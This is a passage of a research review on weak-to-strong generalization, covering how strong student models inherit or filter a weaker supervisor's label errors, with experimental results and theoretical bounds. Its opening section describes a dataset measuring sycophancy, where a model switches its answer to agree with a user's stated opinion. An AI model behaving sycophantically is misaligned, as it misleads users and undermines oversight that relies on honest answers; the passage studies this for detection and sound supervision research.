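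Copying is hard to measure because language models often vary their answers at random. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a dataset built to exclude such variation. Its questions come from anecdotes in which people ask whether they were in the wrong, for instance for not tipping when they picked up food. The researchers put each question to the model Qwen3.6-27B in three neutral phrasings, five times each. They kept a case only if all three phrasings produced the same answer at least four times in five. A model that answered by tossing a coin would pass this filter about 1.3% of the time. The researchers then added a user's opinion that contradicted the model's answer and collected five more answers. They labelled the case sycophantic if at least four answers agreed with the user, and non-sycophantic if at least four matched the original answer. They discarded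 the rest. In the tipping case, the model answered 14 of 15 times under neutral phrasing that the person was not in the wrong. After the user expressed the opposite view, it agreed with the user in 4 of 5 answers.

The finished set has 1,500 items, half of them sycophantic. The researchers chose that balance to test methods for detecting sycophancy, so it isn't an estimate of how often the model is sycophantic.

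This test needs no answer key, so researchers can use it on moral questions and others with no agreed answer. But without a key, it can't show whether a changed answer is worse than the original. A model that accepts a user's correction may be behaving sensibly, because a user's opinion is sometimes good evidence. On factual questions, a researcher who has the true answers can limit the count to changes from right to wrong.

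The test also can't detect a belief the model has already absorbed. A student that learned its grader's misconception about the seasons will repeat it whether or not the prompt contains an opinion. If a user offered the right answer, the student would keep its wrong one and pass as non-sycophantic.

### Where the label errors fall

It is also possible to examine the labels before training, by checking whether their errors fall on questions the student already gets wrong. Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2026), in *SIMIT*, use a statistic for this:

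δ = P(label wrong | model wrong) − P(label wrong | model right).

Suppose the large model, before any fine-tuning, gets 250 of 1,000 questions wrong, and the supervisor's labels contain 300 errors. If 150 of those errors fall on the 250 questions the model gets wrong and 150 on the other 750, the labels' error rates are 60% and 20%, so δ is 40 percentage points. If the errors were spread evenly, 30% of the labels in each group would be wrong and δ would be zero.

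The position of the errors matters because wrong labels confirm the model's mistakes when they fall where it is already wrong. Kaya and colleagues developed the statistic δ for models that answer questions about images and train on labels they generate themselves. Two of the methods they compared gave wrong labels at similar rates, 33% and 35%, but had δ values of 40 and 79 points. Both methods reward the answer the model gives most often, even when that answer is a habitual mistake. In the method the team proposes, the model invents a practice question and its answer, then makes an image to match. This method had a δ of −6.5 points.

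The statistic says nothing about questions that receive no label. A method could skip most of the hard questions and still have a good δ, so the team also reported how often each method supplied a label at all. (The method with a δ of 79 points did so for only a third of questions.)

A student with a separate supervisor can still copy many label errors when δ is low. If only 25 of the 300 label errors fell on questions the student gets wrong, and 275 on questions it gets right, δ would be about −27 points. The labels could correct most of the student's mistakes, but they would also contradict 275 of its correct answers, which it could lose by copying. The second term of the formula, the labels' error rate on questions the student gets right, is therefore worth reporting separately, because it measures how often the student could replace a correct answer with a label error. A high first term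 suggests that the labels will leave the student's existing errors in place.

### Measuring without ground truth

PGR, agreement on supervisor errors, error consistency, the truth-trained control, the drop from the best score and δ all require knowing the true answers. Kaya and colleagues used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to judge whether labels were correct, but the result is only as reliable as the judge. An outside model may well share the misconception the researcher is looking for.

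Plain agreement can be measured without true answers, but it doesn't show how much a student has improved on its supervisor. When the two disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is right. The number of disagreements is therefore the number of errors the student corrected plus the number of correct answers it spoiled, while its improvement is the first number minus the second. A disagrees with its supervisor on 160 questions. From this and the supervisor's score of 70%, one could conclude only that A scores between 54% and 86%. B disagrees twice as often as A but has improved by the same amount.

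Some theoretical work links disagreement to improvement. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) summarises a result in which the student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the disagreement between the two, plus a remainder term. Such results measure error on a continuous scale and often assume that the student can represent the true answer exactly, which nobody can check without knowing that answer.

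Li and Cai (2026) prove in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that unlabelled data cannot always show whether a student has a lower squared error than its supervisor. They construct two situations with the same questions, the same answers from two supervisors and the same trained students, but different correct answers. The student trained on the first supervisor has a higher squared error than that supervisor in one situation and a lower one in the other. Without the correct answers, no procedure can distinguish the two situations, however much data it has. The proof covers a simple class of students, but the underlying problem is general, because comparing supervisors with one another shows where their errors differ but cannot reveal an error they all share.

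They also found, more hopefully, that a modest number of true labels can supply the missing information. In the yes-or-no example, suppose a developer can establish the true answers to 100 of the questions on which A and its supervisor disagree. A will be right on about 75 of them, which implies that across all their disagreements it corrected about 120 of the supervisor's errors and introduced about 40 new ones. To find shared errors, the developer must also check questions on which the two agree. About 21% of A's agreements with its supervisor are shared mistakes, compared with 15% of B's. On superhuman tasks, though, even 100 reliable answers may be hard to get, and those that people can establish will tend to come from the easier questions.

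When no true answers are available, researchers can still use the opinion test and check the student's behaviour. Burns and colleagues suggest that a student that had learned the truth should sometimes disagree with its supervisor, that its answers should be consistent with one another and across different phrasings, and that drawing them out shouldn't require large changes to the model. A student that fails these checks has probably not learned the truth. Passing them is weaker evidence, because a misconception can be consistent too. For example, someone who believes that distance from the sun causes the seasons can consistently say that the whole Earth has summer at the same time.

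## How much did strong students copy weaker supervisors in experiments?

In experiments so far, strong students have nearly always outperformed their weaker supervisors but have also repeated some of the supervisors' errors. The number depends heavily on how easy the errors are to imitate. Much of the evidence comes from Burns and colleagues, who introduced the weak-to-strong experiment in December 2023. Later teams have repeated it with other models, with longer written answers and, in one case, with human supervisors.

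### How much of the gap did students recover?

Burns and colleagues paired supervisors and students of many sizes on language tasks, chess puzzles and the comparisons from ChatGPT's training data. Guessing would score 50% on the language tasks, and the chess puzzles required finding the best next move. The team called its basic method naive fine-tuning because the method trained each student to fit the weak labels and did little to discourage copying.

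| Setting | PGR after naive fine-tuning | As the student gets larger |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, and above 0.4 for some pairs close in size | PGR falls |
| ChatGPT comparisons | Usually about 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | PGR changes little |

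Students beat their supervisors in almost every pairing. On the language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019, typically recovered half the gap. In chess, by contrast, larger students with the smallest supervisors were only about as accurate as smaller students, so they left more of their ability unused.

The chess results may partly reflect a shortage of correct solutions to hard puzzles in the students' training data, rather than copying. A small supervisor probably gets most hard puzzles wrong, so its student sees few correct solutions to them and could do poorly on them without having learned the supervisor's particular wrong moves. In a separate test, the team fine-tuned models only on easy puzzles, with correct answers. On the test set as a whole, these models did better than models that weren't fine-tuned, but on hard puzzles they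 did no better and sometimes slightly worse.

The poor result on the ChatGPT comparisons matters most for current practice, because developers train reward models on such data. Burns and colleagues concluded that basic RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models. They did not settle why the comparisons went so much worse than the language tasks. The base models may not have clearly represented what people want from a chatbot's reply. Consistent with this, PGR rose by about 0.1 to 0.2 when the team first trained the student to write the dataset's replies, without showing it which ones people had preferred.

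### Signs of copying

Burns and colleagues found that the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the end of the first pass through the data when the student was much larger than its supervisor, but usually rose throughout when the two were close in size.

The team measured how much this decline lowered PGR by using the true answers to stop training at the best moment. On the ChatGPT comparisons, this raised PGR by about 0.05. On the language tasks, it raised PGR by about 0.15 compared with the end of training, and by about 0.10 compared with stopping when the student best predicted held-out weak labels. A developer without true answers could therefore have avoided only about a third of the loss on the language tasks. On the ChatGPT comparisons, most of the shortfall must have another cause, because adding 0.05 to a PGR of 0.1 still leaves 85% of the gap. Students may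 have copied errors from the start, or they may never have learned what made one reply better than the other.

How often students agreed with their supervisors is more direct evidence of copying. Agreement was high in all three settings and for students of every size. It was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's own accuracy, which is only possible if the student shared some of the supervisor's errors.

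The way shared errors appeared during training points to copying, though some could come from the student's own ignorance. On three language datasets, the team tracked agreement between student and supervisor at each step of training. Students trained on a small model's labels often improved on those labels at first, then learned the small model's errors. Ignorance alone would not explain why a student first gets a question right and later gets it wrong.

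Students that copied errors could still carry information about the correct answers in their internal activations. On some of the language tasks, the team trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read those activations. Probes trained on true labels scored 72% on the original large model and 78% on a student fine-tuned on weak labels. The 78% was noticeably better than the accuracy of the student's own answers, while full fine-tuning on true labels reached 82%. Training on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the student's activations, even though the student did not always give those answers.

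### Larger students copied fewer errors

Burns and colleagues found that on questions the supervisor got wrong, larger students consistently agreed with it less than smaller students did. One might expect the reverse, since a larger student has more capacity to represent its supervisor. The trend appeared even though the team trained the students to imitate the supervisor and did not stop their training early. It held both for how often students chose the supervisor's wrong answers and for how much probability they gave those answers. Overall agreement with the supervisor also fell with student size on chess and the ChatGPT comparisons.

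The team attributes this to a pretrained model's difficulty in fitting the errors of a smaller one, at least when fine-tuning data is limited. They cite earlier work on knowledge distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs. Those researchers also found it surprisingly hard to make the student match the teacher's predictions, even when the student had ample capacity.

The trend is encouraging, but it probably overstates how much less the larger students copied. The reported figures are raw agreement rates, which include errors a student would have made without copying, and larger models make fewer of those. Suppose a small student repeats 50% of its supervisor's errors, while a control of the same size trained on correct labels makes 30% of them anyway. A large student repeats 30%, and its control makes 10%. Raw agreement is 20 percentage points lower for the large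 student, but both students exceed their controls by 20 points.

The chess results also show that lower agreement doesn't always mean better answers. Larger students agreed less with their supervisors but also recovered less of the gap. A student can disagree with its supervisor by replacing a good move with a bad one, or one bad move with another.

### Changing how easy the errors are to imitate

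Burns and colleagues suspected that if two students are equally good at a task, the one that is better at imitating its supervisor's labels will learn less of the truth from them. They tested this by constructing supervisors whose errors were easy or hard to imitate.

The first of these experiments used SciQ, a set of simple science questions. The team took a medium-sized model from the GPT-4 family and recorded its internal representation of each question, which is a long list of numbers called features. The supervisor and student were both linear classifiers, but the supervisor used only the first part of the list, while the student used more of it. The student could therefore imitate the supervisor perfectly by giving the extra features no weight. The team trained the supervisor on 10,000 examples with true answers and had it label another 13,000 for the student. They then compared three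 kinds of label.

- **Labels from the supervisor.** Students scored little better than the supervisor and agreed with it far more often than it was right. Agreement fell short of 100%, which the team attributed to limited data and a mild penalty on large weights.
- **Random errors.** The team started from true answers and flipped enough of them at random to match the supervisor's accuracy. Students trained on these labels scored well above the labels' own accuracy.
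- **A mixture.** The team took a supervisor that used 300 features and flipped some of its labels at random. A student that used all the features recovered roughly the accuracy this supervisor had before the flips.

With the mixture of errors, the student removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones. Suppose a supervisor is right 80% of the time, and random flips lower the accuracy of its labels to 70%. The student would get back to about 80% but no higher. A developer who saw only the labels and the student's score might conclude from the 10-point gain that the student had corrected the supervisor's systematic errors, when it had only averaged out the random ones.

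In another experiment, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned students on six sets of labels for each language dataset. A small model produced one set. The other five, including those with the random and longest-question errors described earlier, were true answers with enough labels flipped to match the small model's error rate.

| Which labels were wrong | How a student could predict the errors |
|---|---|
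| Those the small model got wrong | By learning the small model's weaknesses |
| Randomly chosen questions | It could not |
| The longest questions | From their length |
| The shortest questions | From their length |
| Questions on which the ceiling model was least confident | From its own uncertainty |
| Questions the ceiling model got right with most confidence | By reversing its most confident answers |

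PGR differed widely between these sets, although all were equally accurate. Students began to copy the errors much sooner when the longest questions had the wrong labels than when the small model supplied the labels. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training. Knowing a supervisor's accuracy is therefore little help in predicting what its student will learn, unless one also knows how the supervisor's errors are distributed.

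Experimenters can therefore get a high PGR by choosing errors that a student can't predict, as the team acknowledged. Random errors are the easiest choice, but they have little in common with the mistakes people make when supervising a system they don't understand.

### Putting the supervisor's answer in the prompt

In the most extreme version of the experiment, Burns and colleagues made imitation trivial by adding a line to every prompt in the language tasks: "I think this is {weak_label}. What do you think?" They replaced the placeholder with "correct" or "incorrect" to match the small supervisor model's prediction. The student could then fit the labels by repeating that word, without learning anything about the supervisor's weaknesses.

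Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 (±0.003), meaning the students did almost exactly as well as their supervisors. A modified training method that rewards a student for confidence in its own answers had reached a PGR of about 0.8 on the original prompts. With the added line, it averaged 0.046 but still helped noticeably on several tasks.

The added line resembles a sycophancy test, which measures how a finished model responds to an opinion. In this experiment, however, training rewarded agreement on every example. The result therefore does not show that the models were sycophantic before this training, or how often a chatbot would accept a user's false belief. The student may not even have treated the line as somebody's opinion, since copying the word "correct" would fit the labels equally well whatever the word meant.

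The PGR figures also can't show whether the students had lost the ability to answer correctly. A student might have repeated the supervisor's view when the prompt included it and answered correctly when it didn't. To find out, an experimenter would have to train students on prompts that include the supervisor's view, then test them on prompts that leave it out.

The experiment shows that the original results depended heavily on the supervisor being hard to imitate. The only change was that the student had an easier way to predict the supervisor's answers, including its errors, and almost all of the student's improvement over the supervisor disappeared. Similar cues can occur in ordinary training, where a user may state a view in a prompt and then prefer the reply that agrees with it.

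### Why human supervisors may be easier to copy

Burns and colleagues warned that future models may imitate people much more easily than their students imitated small models. This difference in imitation saliency could reverse the favourable trend with size. In the experiment, a larger student knew more about the tasks but probably knew little more about the small model's errors. With a human supervisor, the additional pretraining would also teach the student more about the supervisor's errors. For example, a larger model would know more about the seasons and about people's mistaken beliefs about them.

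For the idealised Bayesian student from earlier, it took 236 mistaken labels to cancel a 1,000-bit advantage for the truth. If a larger model understood people so well that this advantage shrank to 100 bits, 24 mistaken labels would be enough to mislead it, even though it knew more.

The experiments with small supervisors can't show whether the trend would reverse, because that depends on which kind of knowledge grows faster. The tests with easy-to-imitate errors support the concern, because students lost most of their advantage once they could predict the supervisor well. But these tests used artificial errors, so they don't show how well a large model can predict a real person's mistakes from a limited number of labels.

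The team also warned of pretraining leakage, the possibility that students had already seen the right answers in human writing. Some of their other results fit this explanation. On seven of the language tasks, they gave models a few correctly labelled examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning them. For the largest models, five examples often worked about as well as fine-tuning, which suggests that these models already had the knowledge they needed. Chess is a partial contrast, because the pretraining data included many games but recorded the moves people had played, which were not always the best ones. Students recovered less of the gap in chess when their supervisors were much weaker.

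To test leakage more directly, Burns and colleagues used image recognition. The supervisor was AlexNet, an early image-recognition network that correctly named the object in a picture 56.6% of the time. The students were classifiers built on DINO models, which had learned from unlabeled images. A student built on the smaller DINO model reached 60.7%, against a ceiling of 63.7%, for a PGR of 0.58. A student built on a stronger DINO model reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of 0.42.

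Students can therefore outperform a supervisor without having seen the right answers in pretraining. The result is less reassuring about scale than about leakage, because the stronger student recovered a smaller share of its gap. The team trained only a simple classifier on top of each DINO model and left the rest of the model unchanged, which may have made AlexNet's errors harder to fit than they would have been with full fine-tuning.

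Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced when in pretraining this ability develops in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They took snapshots saved during the pretraining of two open language models, 154 from Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B. They trained each snapshot as a student on labels from a smaller model, such as Pythia-1B or OLMo-1B. The tasks were to predict which of two replies people would find more helpful, or which was less harmful.

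Students made from roughly the first 15 Pythia snapshots failed to beat their supervisor. Students made from later snapshots did better, until the gains levelled off and began to fluctuate. The students' results closely tracked how accurately a linear probe could read the right answer from a snapshot's activations. For Pythia on the harmlessness task, the probe's accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in those results.

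These findings support the view that a student overrules its supervisor only on subjects it has already learned something about. They do not settle the question of leakage, because early snapshots had seen fewer human answers but also had less general understanding, and either could explain why they failed. In simulations with artificial data, Yao and colleagues also found the familiar pattern of well-prepared students soon beating their supervisor, then slowly drifting back towards its level with prolonged training.

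### Repeating the experiment with open models

EleutherAI repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download. A half-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model supervised an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The team used 25 language datasets and set aside four on which every model was nearly perfect. The student beat its supervisor on all the other 21. Most of these runs used a mild form of the confidence-rewarding method, but the team found only weak evidence that it improved on ordinary training.

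Several other changes to the training also failed to help consistently. EleutherAI suggested that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already draw out nearly everything a student of this size knows about these tasks, and warned that the result might not hold for larger models. Given this replication, the gains found by Burns and colleagues are unlikely to have depended on something peculiar to OpenAI's models. The replication is weaker evidence about copying, because a student can have a positive PGR and still share many of its supervisor's errors.

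*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) studied these gains in 12 pairs of open models on 15 of the same tasks, and offers another way to understand them. In its starting example, a large model scores 60% on a task without fine-tuning, its small but specially trained supervisor scores 70%, and the student ends up at 75%. This is possible if the two models have different knowledge. The student can learn from correct labels on questions it would have got wrong, and keep some of its own answers where the labels are wrong. A student can therefore gain a lot from its supervisor's correct answers and still copy many of the incorrect ones.

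Harder tests have produced smaller gains. In 2026, Wen and colleagues built datasets of chat preferences, mathematics and code that a model could not solve just by remembering its pretraining text. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the chat preferences, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Most methods reached only about 0.2 across the three tasks.

These scores are well below the best ones on the original language tasks. Less leakage is one plausible reason, but the student also had only four billion parameters and the tests included questions from unfamiliar sources, which could also have lowered the scores. AI research agents later found training methods that raised the same student's PGR on chat preferences to 0.97, so the low scores don't mean that it lacked the ability.

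### Written solutions

*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) asked students for complete written answers, whereas the experiments described so far asked for a choice or a single chess move. Small models wrote database queries, solutions to school mathematics problems, and replies to instructions, some of them unsafe. The researchers then fine-tuned larger models on this work. The models had between 2 and 70 billion parameters.

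Again, the larger models beat their supervisors on every task but did much worse than the same models trained on correct answers. Ye and colleagues attribute this gap to the models imitating errors in the training data. As a real-world example, they cite GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, which learned to reproduce the kinds of bugs that human programmers write.

In normal post-training, a second stage based on comparisons might correct such errors. Ye and colleagues tested this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. When a small model also supplied the comparisons, DPO helped little or not at all, and sometimes made the student worse. DPO improved the same student when the comparisons were always correct, so the copied errors were correctable, but the small model's comparisons were too unreliable to correct them.

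DPO penalises a model for moving away from its starting point. When the penalty was weak, the student learned the mistakes in the comparisons. A strong penalty prevented this, but it also kept the student too close to its starting point to unlearn the errors from the first stage. If this holds for RLHF more generally, developers can't count on its later stages to remove errors that a model copied in earlier ones.

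Copying can also do harm when a model learns from another's reasoning. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had small models write step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, then fine-tuned larger student models on them. They trained students either on all of the solutions or only on those that reached the correct final answer. The table gives MATH benchmark scores for a seven-billion-parameter student, which scored 60.2% before this training.

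| Supervisor | Supervisor's score | Student trained on all solutions | Student trained on correct solutions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 32.2% | 52.0% | 69.2% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 59.0% | 71.2% | 79.0% |

With the weakest supervisor, the student got worse, losing about 8 points. Yet by the usual formula it recovered 41% of the gap, because 52.0% is still well above the supervisor's 32.2%. (The ceiling here is 80.2%, the student's score after reinforcement learning.)

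Filtering out the incorrect solutions raised the student's score by 17 points with the weaker supervisor and by 8 points with the stronger one. Copying probably explains part of this difference, but the filter also left fewer solutions, probably from easier problems. It is unclear whether the student repeated particular mistakes or picked up a generally poorer way of reasoning. The filter requires the correct final answers, which a supervisor of superhuman work would not have.

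Flawed reasoning often still helped students. Yuan and colleagues found that most of their students improved even when they trained on all of the solutions. With the 1.5-billion-parameter supervisor, the score of a 14-billion-parameter student rose from 62.2% to 70.2% on the same benchmark. Yuan and colleagues argue that students mainly learn how to set out a long argument, so a solution can help even if its final answer is wrong. That benefit may have outweighed the harm from copying except where the supervisor was very weak.

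### People as supervisors

Experiments with small models as supervisors can't show how far a student would copy a person, so experiments with human labels are particularly valuable. In one, Ye and colleagues had workers answer instructions and compare replies under time limits, which made their work less reliable, and trained a 70-billion-parameter model on the results. DPO again did worse than the team's alternative, which uses the comparisons to decide whether to replace a human answer in the training data with one the model wrote. The model trained this way did better than the one trained on the original human answers, so training on those answers had not brought out all the model could do.

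The study did not measure how many of the workers' errors the student repeated, so it can't confirm or refute the concern about imitation saliency. Hurried work is also an imperfect way to simulate the problem, because time pressure probably causes more careless slips than lasting misconceptions, and slips are the hardest errors for a student to copy.

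## Which of a supervisor's errors does a student inherit, in theory?

In several theorems, a student inherits the part of its supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. A model can represent a pattern if some setting of its adjustable parameters would reproduce it.

Suppose a teacher marks handwritten essays, and a developer trains a model to predict her marks from typed copies. She gives long essays 3 points too many and short ones 3 too few. She also adds 4 points for tidy handwriting and subtracts 4 for untidy handwriting. Half the essays are long, half of the essays of each length are tidy, and the handwriting is unrelated to the content. Her errors are therefore +7, +1, −1 and −7, each on a quarter of the essays, and their average square is 25.

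The model can learn the length bias, because the typed copy shows how long an essay is. It can't see the handwriting, so the best it can do is predict her average mark for essays with the same text, where the handwriting errors cancel. The model's squared error is therefore 3² = 9. If she were instead off by 4 points for length and 3 for handwriting, her own squared error would still be 25, but the model's would be 16.

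The two biases are like the perpendicular sides of a right triangle, and the teacher's total error is the longest side (3² + 4² = 5²). Through training, the student inherits only the bias that lies among the patterns it can represent.

The example assumes that the student has unlimited labels, minimises squared error and can represent the true marks. Li and Cai give a version without the last assumption:

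student's squared error = *A* + inherited part of the supervisor's squared error

student's gain over the supervisor = filtered part − *A*

Here *A* is the error that would remain if the student trained on true marks. Suppose the true marks also depend on drawings that the typed copies leave out, and this makes *A* equal to 20. The student's error is then 20 + 9 = 29, which is higher than the teacher's error of 25, even though the student filtered out 16 of that 25.

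### Disagreement as a sign of improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this picture into a guarantee:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between student and supervisor.

All three quantities are average squared differences. Charikar and colleagues call the disagreement the *misfit*. In the essay example, the model's predictions always differ from the teacher's marks by 4 points, so the misfit is 16 and the model's error is 25 − 16 = 9.

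The proof is geometric. Each possible set of answers is a point, and the squared distance between two points is the average squared difference between their answers. The answers a student can give form a region that contains the truth but usually not the supervisor, and training picks the point in that region nearest to the supervisor. The theorem requires the region to be *convex*, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so the student can move straight towards the truth without leaving the region. If the angle at the student between the lines to the truth and to the supervisor were less than 90°, a small step towards the truth would also bring the student closer to the supervisor, and the student would not have been at the nearest point. The angle is therefore at least 90°. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from supervisor to truth is at least the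 sum of the squared distances from supervisor to student and from student to truth.

Convexity holds when developers train only the last, linear layer of a model. Without convexity, the guarantee can fail badly. Suppose a supervisor gives marks that are 6 points too high, and its student can give only the true marks or marks that are 10 points too high. Training picks the inflated marks because they are 4 points from the supervisor's, while the true marks are 6 points away. The student's squared error is then 100, compared with 36 for the supervisor and the maximum of 20 that the inequality would have allowed the student.

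Charikar and colleagues also considered a student that can only approximate the truth and has limited labels. This adds terms to the inequality that shrink as the approximation improves and the number of labels grows. In their experiments on synthetic and real data, the gain closely matched the misfit. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the result to other losses, including cross-entropy, which developers use for classification. It also relaxed the convexity requirement by blending *k* student models, which adds an error term that vanishes as *k* grows.

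### When copying a mistake would cost accuracy elsewhere

A student can also correct errors that it can detect. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) studies this for classification, with a supervisor whose mistakes follow a fixed rule with no randomness.

Their example is a crude supervisor for film reviews. It labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse is true, and otherwise gives no label. A review that praises a film about a horrible crime gets the wrong label. But the same review can be written in many ways, and versions that use "incredible" instead get the right label. A student that treats texts with similar meanings alike can't fit the wrong label without also getting those versions wrong, so it fits the labels best overall by ignoring the mistake.

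This argument needs two conditions. The student must be *robust*, which means that it gives most examples the same label as their neighbours, such as their paraphrases. The data must also satisfy an *expansion* condition, which links correctly labelled examples to wrongly labelled ones. For any sizeable share of the correctly labelled examples that the student could get right, the neighbours of those examples must include more than *c* times that share of the wrongly labelled ones. For instance, if *c* = 0.8 and the share is half, the neighbours must include more than 40% of the wrongly labelled examples.

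For a student that always treats neighbours alike, and fits the labels reasonably well, Lang and colleagues prove that

student's error ≤ *d* + α(1 − 1.5*c*),

where α is the share of labels that are wrong and *d* is how often the student disagrees with the labels. If 20% of the labels are wrong, the student disagrees with 20% of them and *c* is 0.9, its error is at most 13%. With no expansion (*c* = 0), the bound would be 40%, which is no help.

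Disagreement between the student and the supervisor's labels raises the expansion bound but lowers the misfit theorem's bound for squared error. The misfit theorem assumes the student has fitted the labels as closely as it can, so any remaining disagreement is error in the labels that it could not fit. The expansion bound also covers students that disagree with the labels because they fitted them poorly.

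Lang and colleagues tested the film-review example on a dataset from IMDb. Their student was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a language model that turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. They reported the student's worst error in five runs, and the results differed between the two kinds of review.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's error | 11% | 33% |
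| Measured expansion (*c*) | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Theoretical limit on the student's error | 5% | 37% |
| Student's actual error | 4% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the supervisor's mistakes where expansion was high, but made no net corrections where it was low. The result also depends on the choice of student. A student given only the list of words in a review could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", reproduce the supervisor's rule exactly and correct none of its mistakes.

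Expansion offers less protection against a misconception about the subject itself. If a grader rejects the tilt explanation of the seasons however it is worded, the paraphrases of a wrongly labelled answer are wrongly labelled too. A student can then fit her mistake and remain robust.

### Equally accurate supervisors can have different value

Li and Cai show why the most accurate supervisor may not be the best choice for a developer who has several available. In the essay example, two teachers with the same squared error of 25 produced students with squared errors of 9 and 16. A teacher who was off by 1 point for length and 7 for handwriting would have a squared error of 50, but her student's would be only 1.

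The same problem arises when a developer averages several supervisors' answers and gives more weight to the accurate ones. This weighting nearly discards a supervisor whose errors are large but easy for the student to filter out. Li and Cai prove that it can make the student's error above its floor *A* any number of times larger than the best weights would.

To choose well, a developer must know which errors the student will inherit. Li and Cai's proof, described earlier, used two situations that look identical without the true answers. These situations, worlds X and Y in the table below, also call for opposite choices. Each question has three features, *u*, *z* and *v*, and an independent coin toss sets each of them to +1 or −1. The student can use *u* and *z* but not *v*. The two supervisors answer every question by formula:

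- Supervisor 1: 2*u* + *z* + *v*
- Supervisor 2: −2*u* + *z* − *v*

A student trained on supervisor 1 learns 2*u* + *z*, and one trained on supervisor 2 learns −2*u* + *z*. The two worlds differ only in their true answers.

| | World X | World Y |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | ½*u* + *v* | −½*u* − *v* |
| Squared error of supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Squared error of its student | 4.25 | 8.25 |
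| Squared error of supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Squared error of its student | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Best weight on supervisor 1 in a blend | 5/8 | 3/8 |

In world X, for example, supervisor 1 is off by (2*u* + *z* + *v*) − (½*u* + *v*) = 1.5*u* + *z*, so its squared error is 1.5² + 1² = 3.25. Its student makes the same error and also misses *v*, which adds 1 to the squared error. A developer in world X should therefore use supervisor 1's answers directly, while one in world Y should train a student on them. The best blend of the two supervisors also differs between the worlds. Any procedure that relies on unlabelled data will behave the same way in both worlds, so in at least one of them it will be wrong at least half the time about whether training helps.

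The student that improves more on its supervisor isn't always the better student either. In world X, supervisor 2's student does better than its supervisor by 3 and supervisor 1's student does worse than its own by 1, but supervisor 1's student is still much more accurate.

The developer can make these choices with a limited number of clean labels, meaning true answers. In the example, the developer needs to know only whether the true answer tends to rise or fall with *u*. In general, the students of *m* supervisors differ in at most *m* − 1 independent ways, so the developer has at most *m* − 1 numbers to estimate. With *n* clean labels, the expected extra error from imperfect weights is at most *s*²(*m* − 1)/*n*, where *s*² is an upper limit on the average squared label. For three supervisors and 200 clean labels, that limit is 1% of *s*². It does not depend on how many features the student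 has.

A developer needs more labels to tell whether a student beats its supervisor when the two perform similarly, and halving the gap between them quadruples the number. In one of Li and Cai's simulations, judging every supervisor correctly nine times out of ten took about 175 clean labels for 2 supervisors and 749 for 256 when the comparisons were independent. When the comparisons duplicated one another, it took 100 to 110 labels regardless of the number of supervisors. Labels drawn at random can still miss rare kinds of question.

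We don't know how often accuracy misleads in practice, because all of Li and Cai's experiments are synthetic. In a set of supervisors they constructed, the correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors spread evenly in all directions and 0.34 when the errors had more structure. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* does provide related evidence from language models. In its experiments, gains tended to be larger when the supervisor and the student were less alike.

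### Early stopping, penalties and scarce labels

With unlimited labels and unlimited training, a student inherits every error it can represent. Real training is limited in several ways, each of which can prevent the student from inheriting some of these errors.

Stopping training early can keep a student from inheriting some of its supervisor's errors. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, studied two-layer networks in which only the output layer learns. The student has far more neurons than its supervisor, and its answers are a sum of components that it learns at different speeds. After training for time *t*, it has learned a share 1 − e<sup>−ψ*t*</sup> of the supervisor's version of a component, where ψ is the speed. At *t* = 5, it has learned 99% of a component with speed 1 but only 5% of one with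 speed 0.01. By *t* = 500 it has learned more than 99% of both, and with unlimited time it reproduces the supervisor exactly. If the truth lies in fast components and much of the error in slow ones, the student can beat its supervisor by stopping after it has learned the fast components but before it learns the slow ones.

Oliveira and Paquette also found that a student's error can't fall below the square of its supervisor's, when both errors are measured relative to the size of the true signal. A supervisor with an error of 0.1 could at best produce a student with an error of 0.01. Some simple tasks allow about this much improvement. On tasks that combine several patterns, there may be no single stopping time that suits every pattern.

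Penalties on large weights can have a similar effect. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analysed linear models trained with such a penalty. If the penalty was too small, the supervisor fitted some of the noise in its training labels, and a student with a suitable penalty can remove part of that noise. If the supervisor's penalty was at or above its best value, no student with the same kind of penalty can outperform the supervisor. A student can still do so with a penalty better matched to the task, which pretraining might provide.

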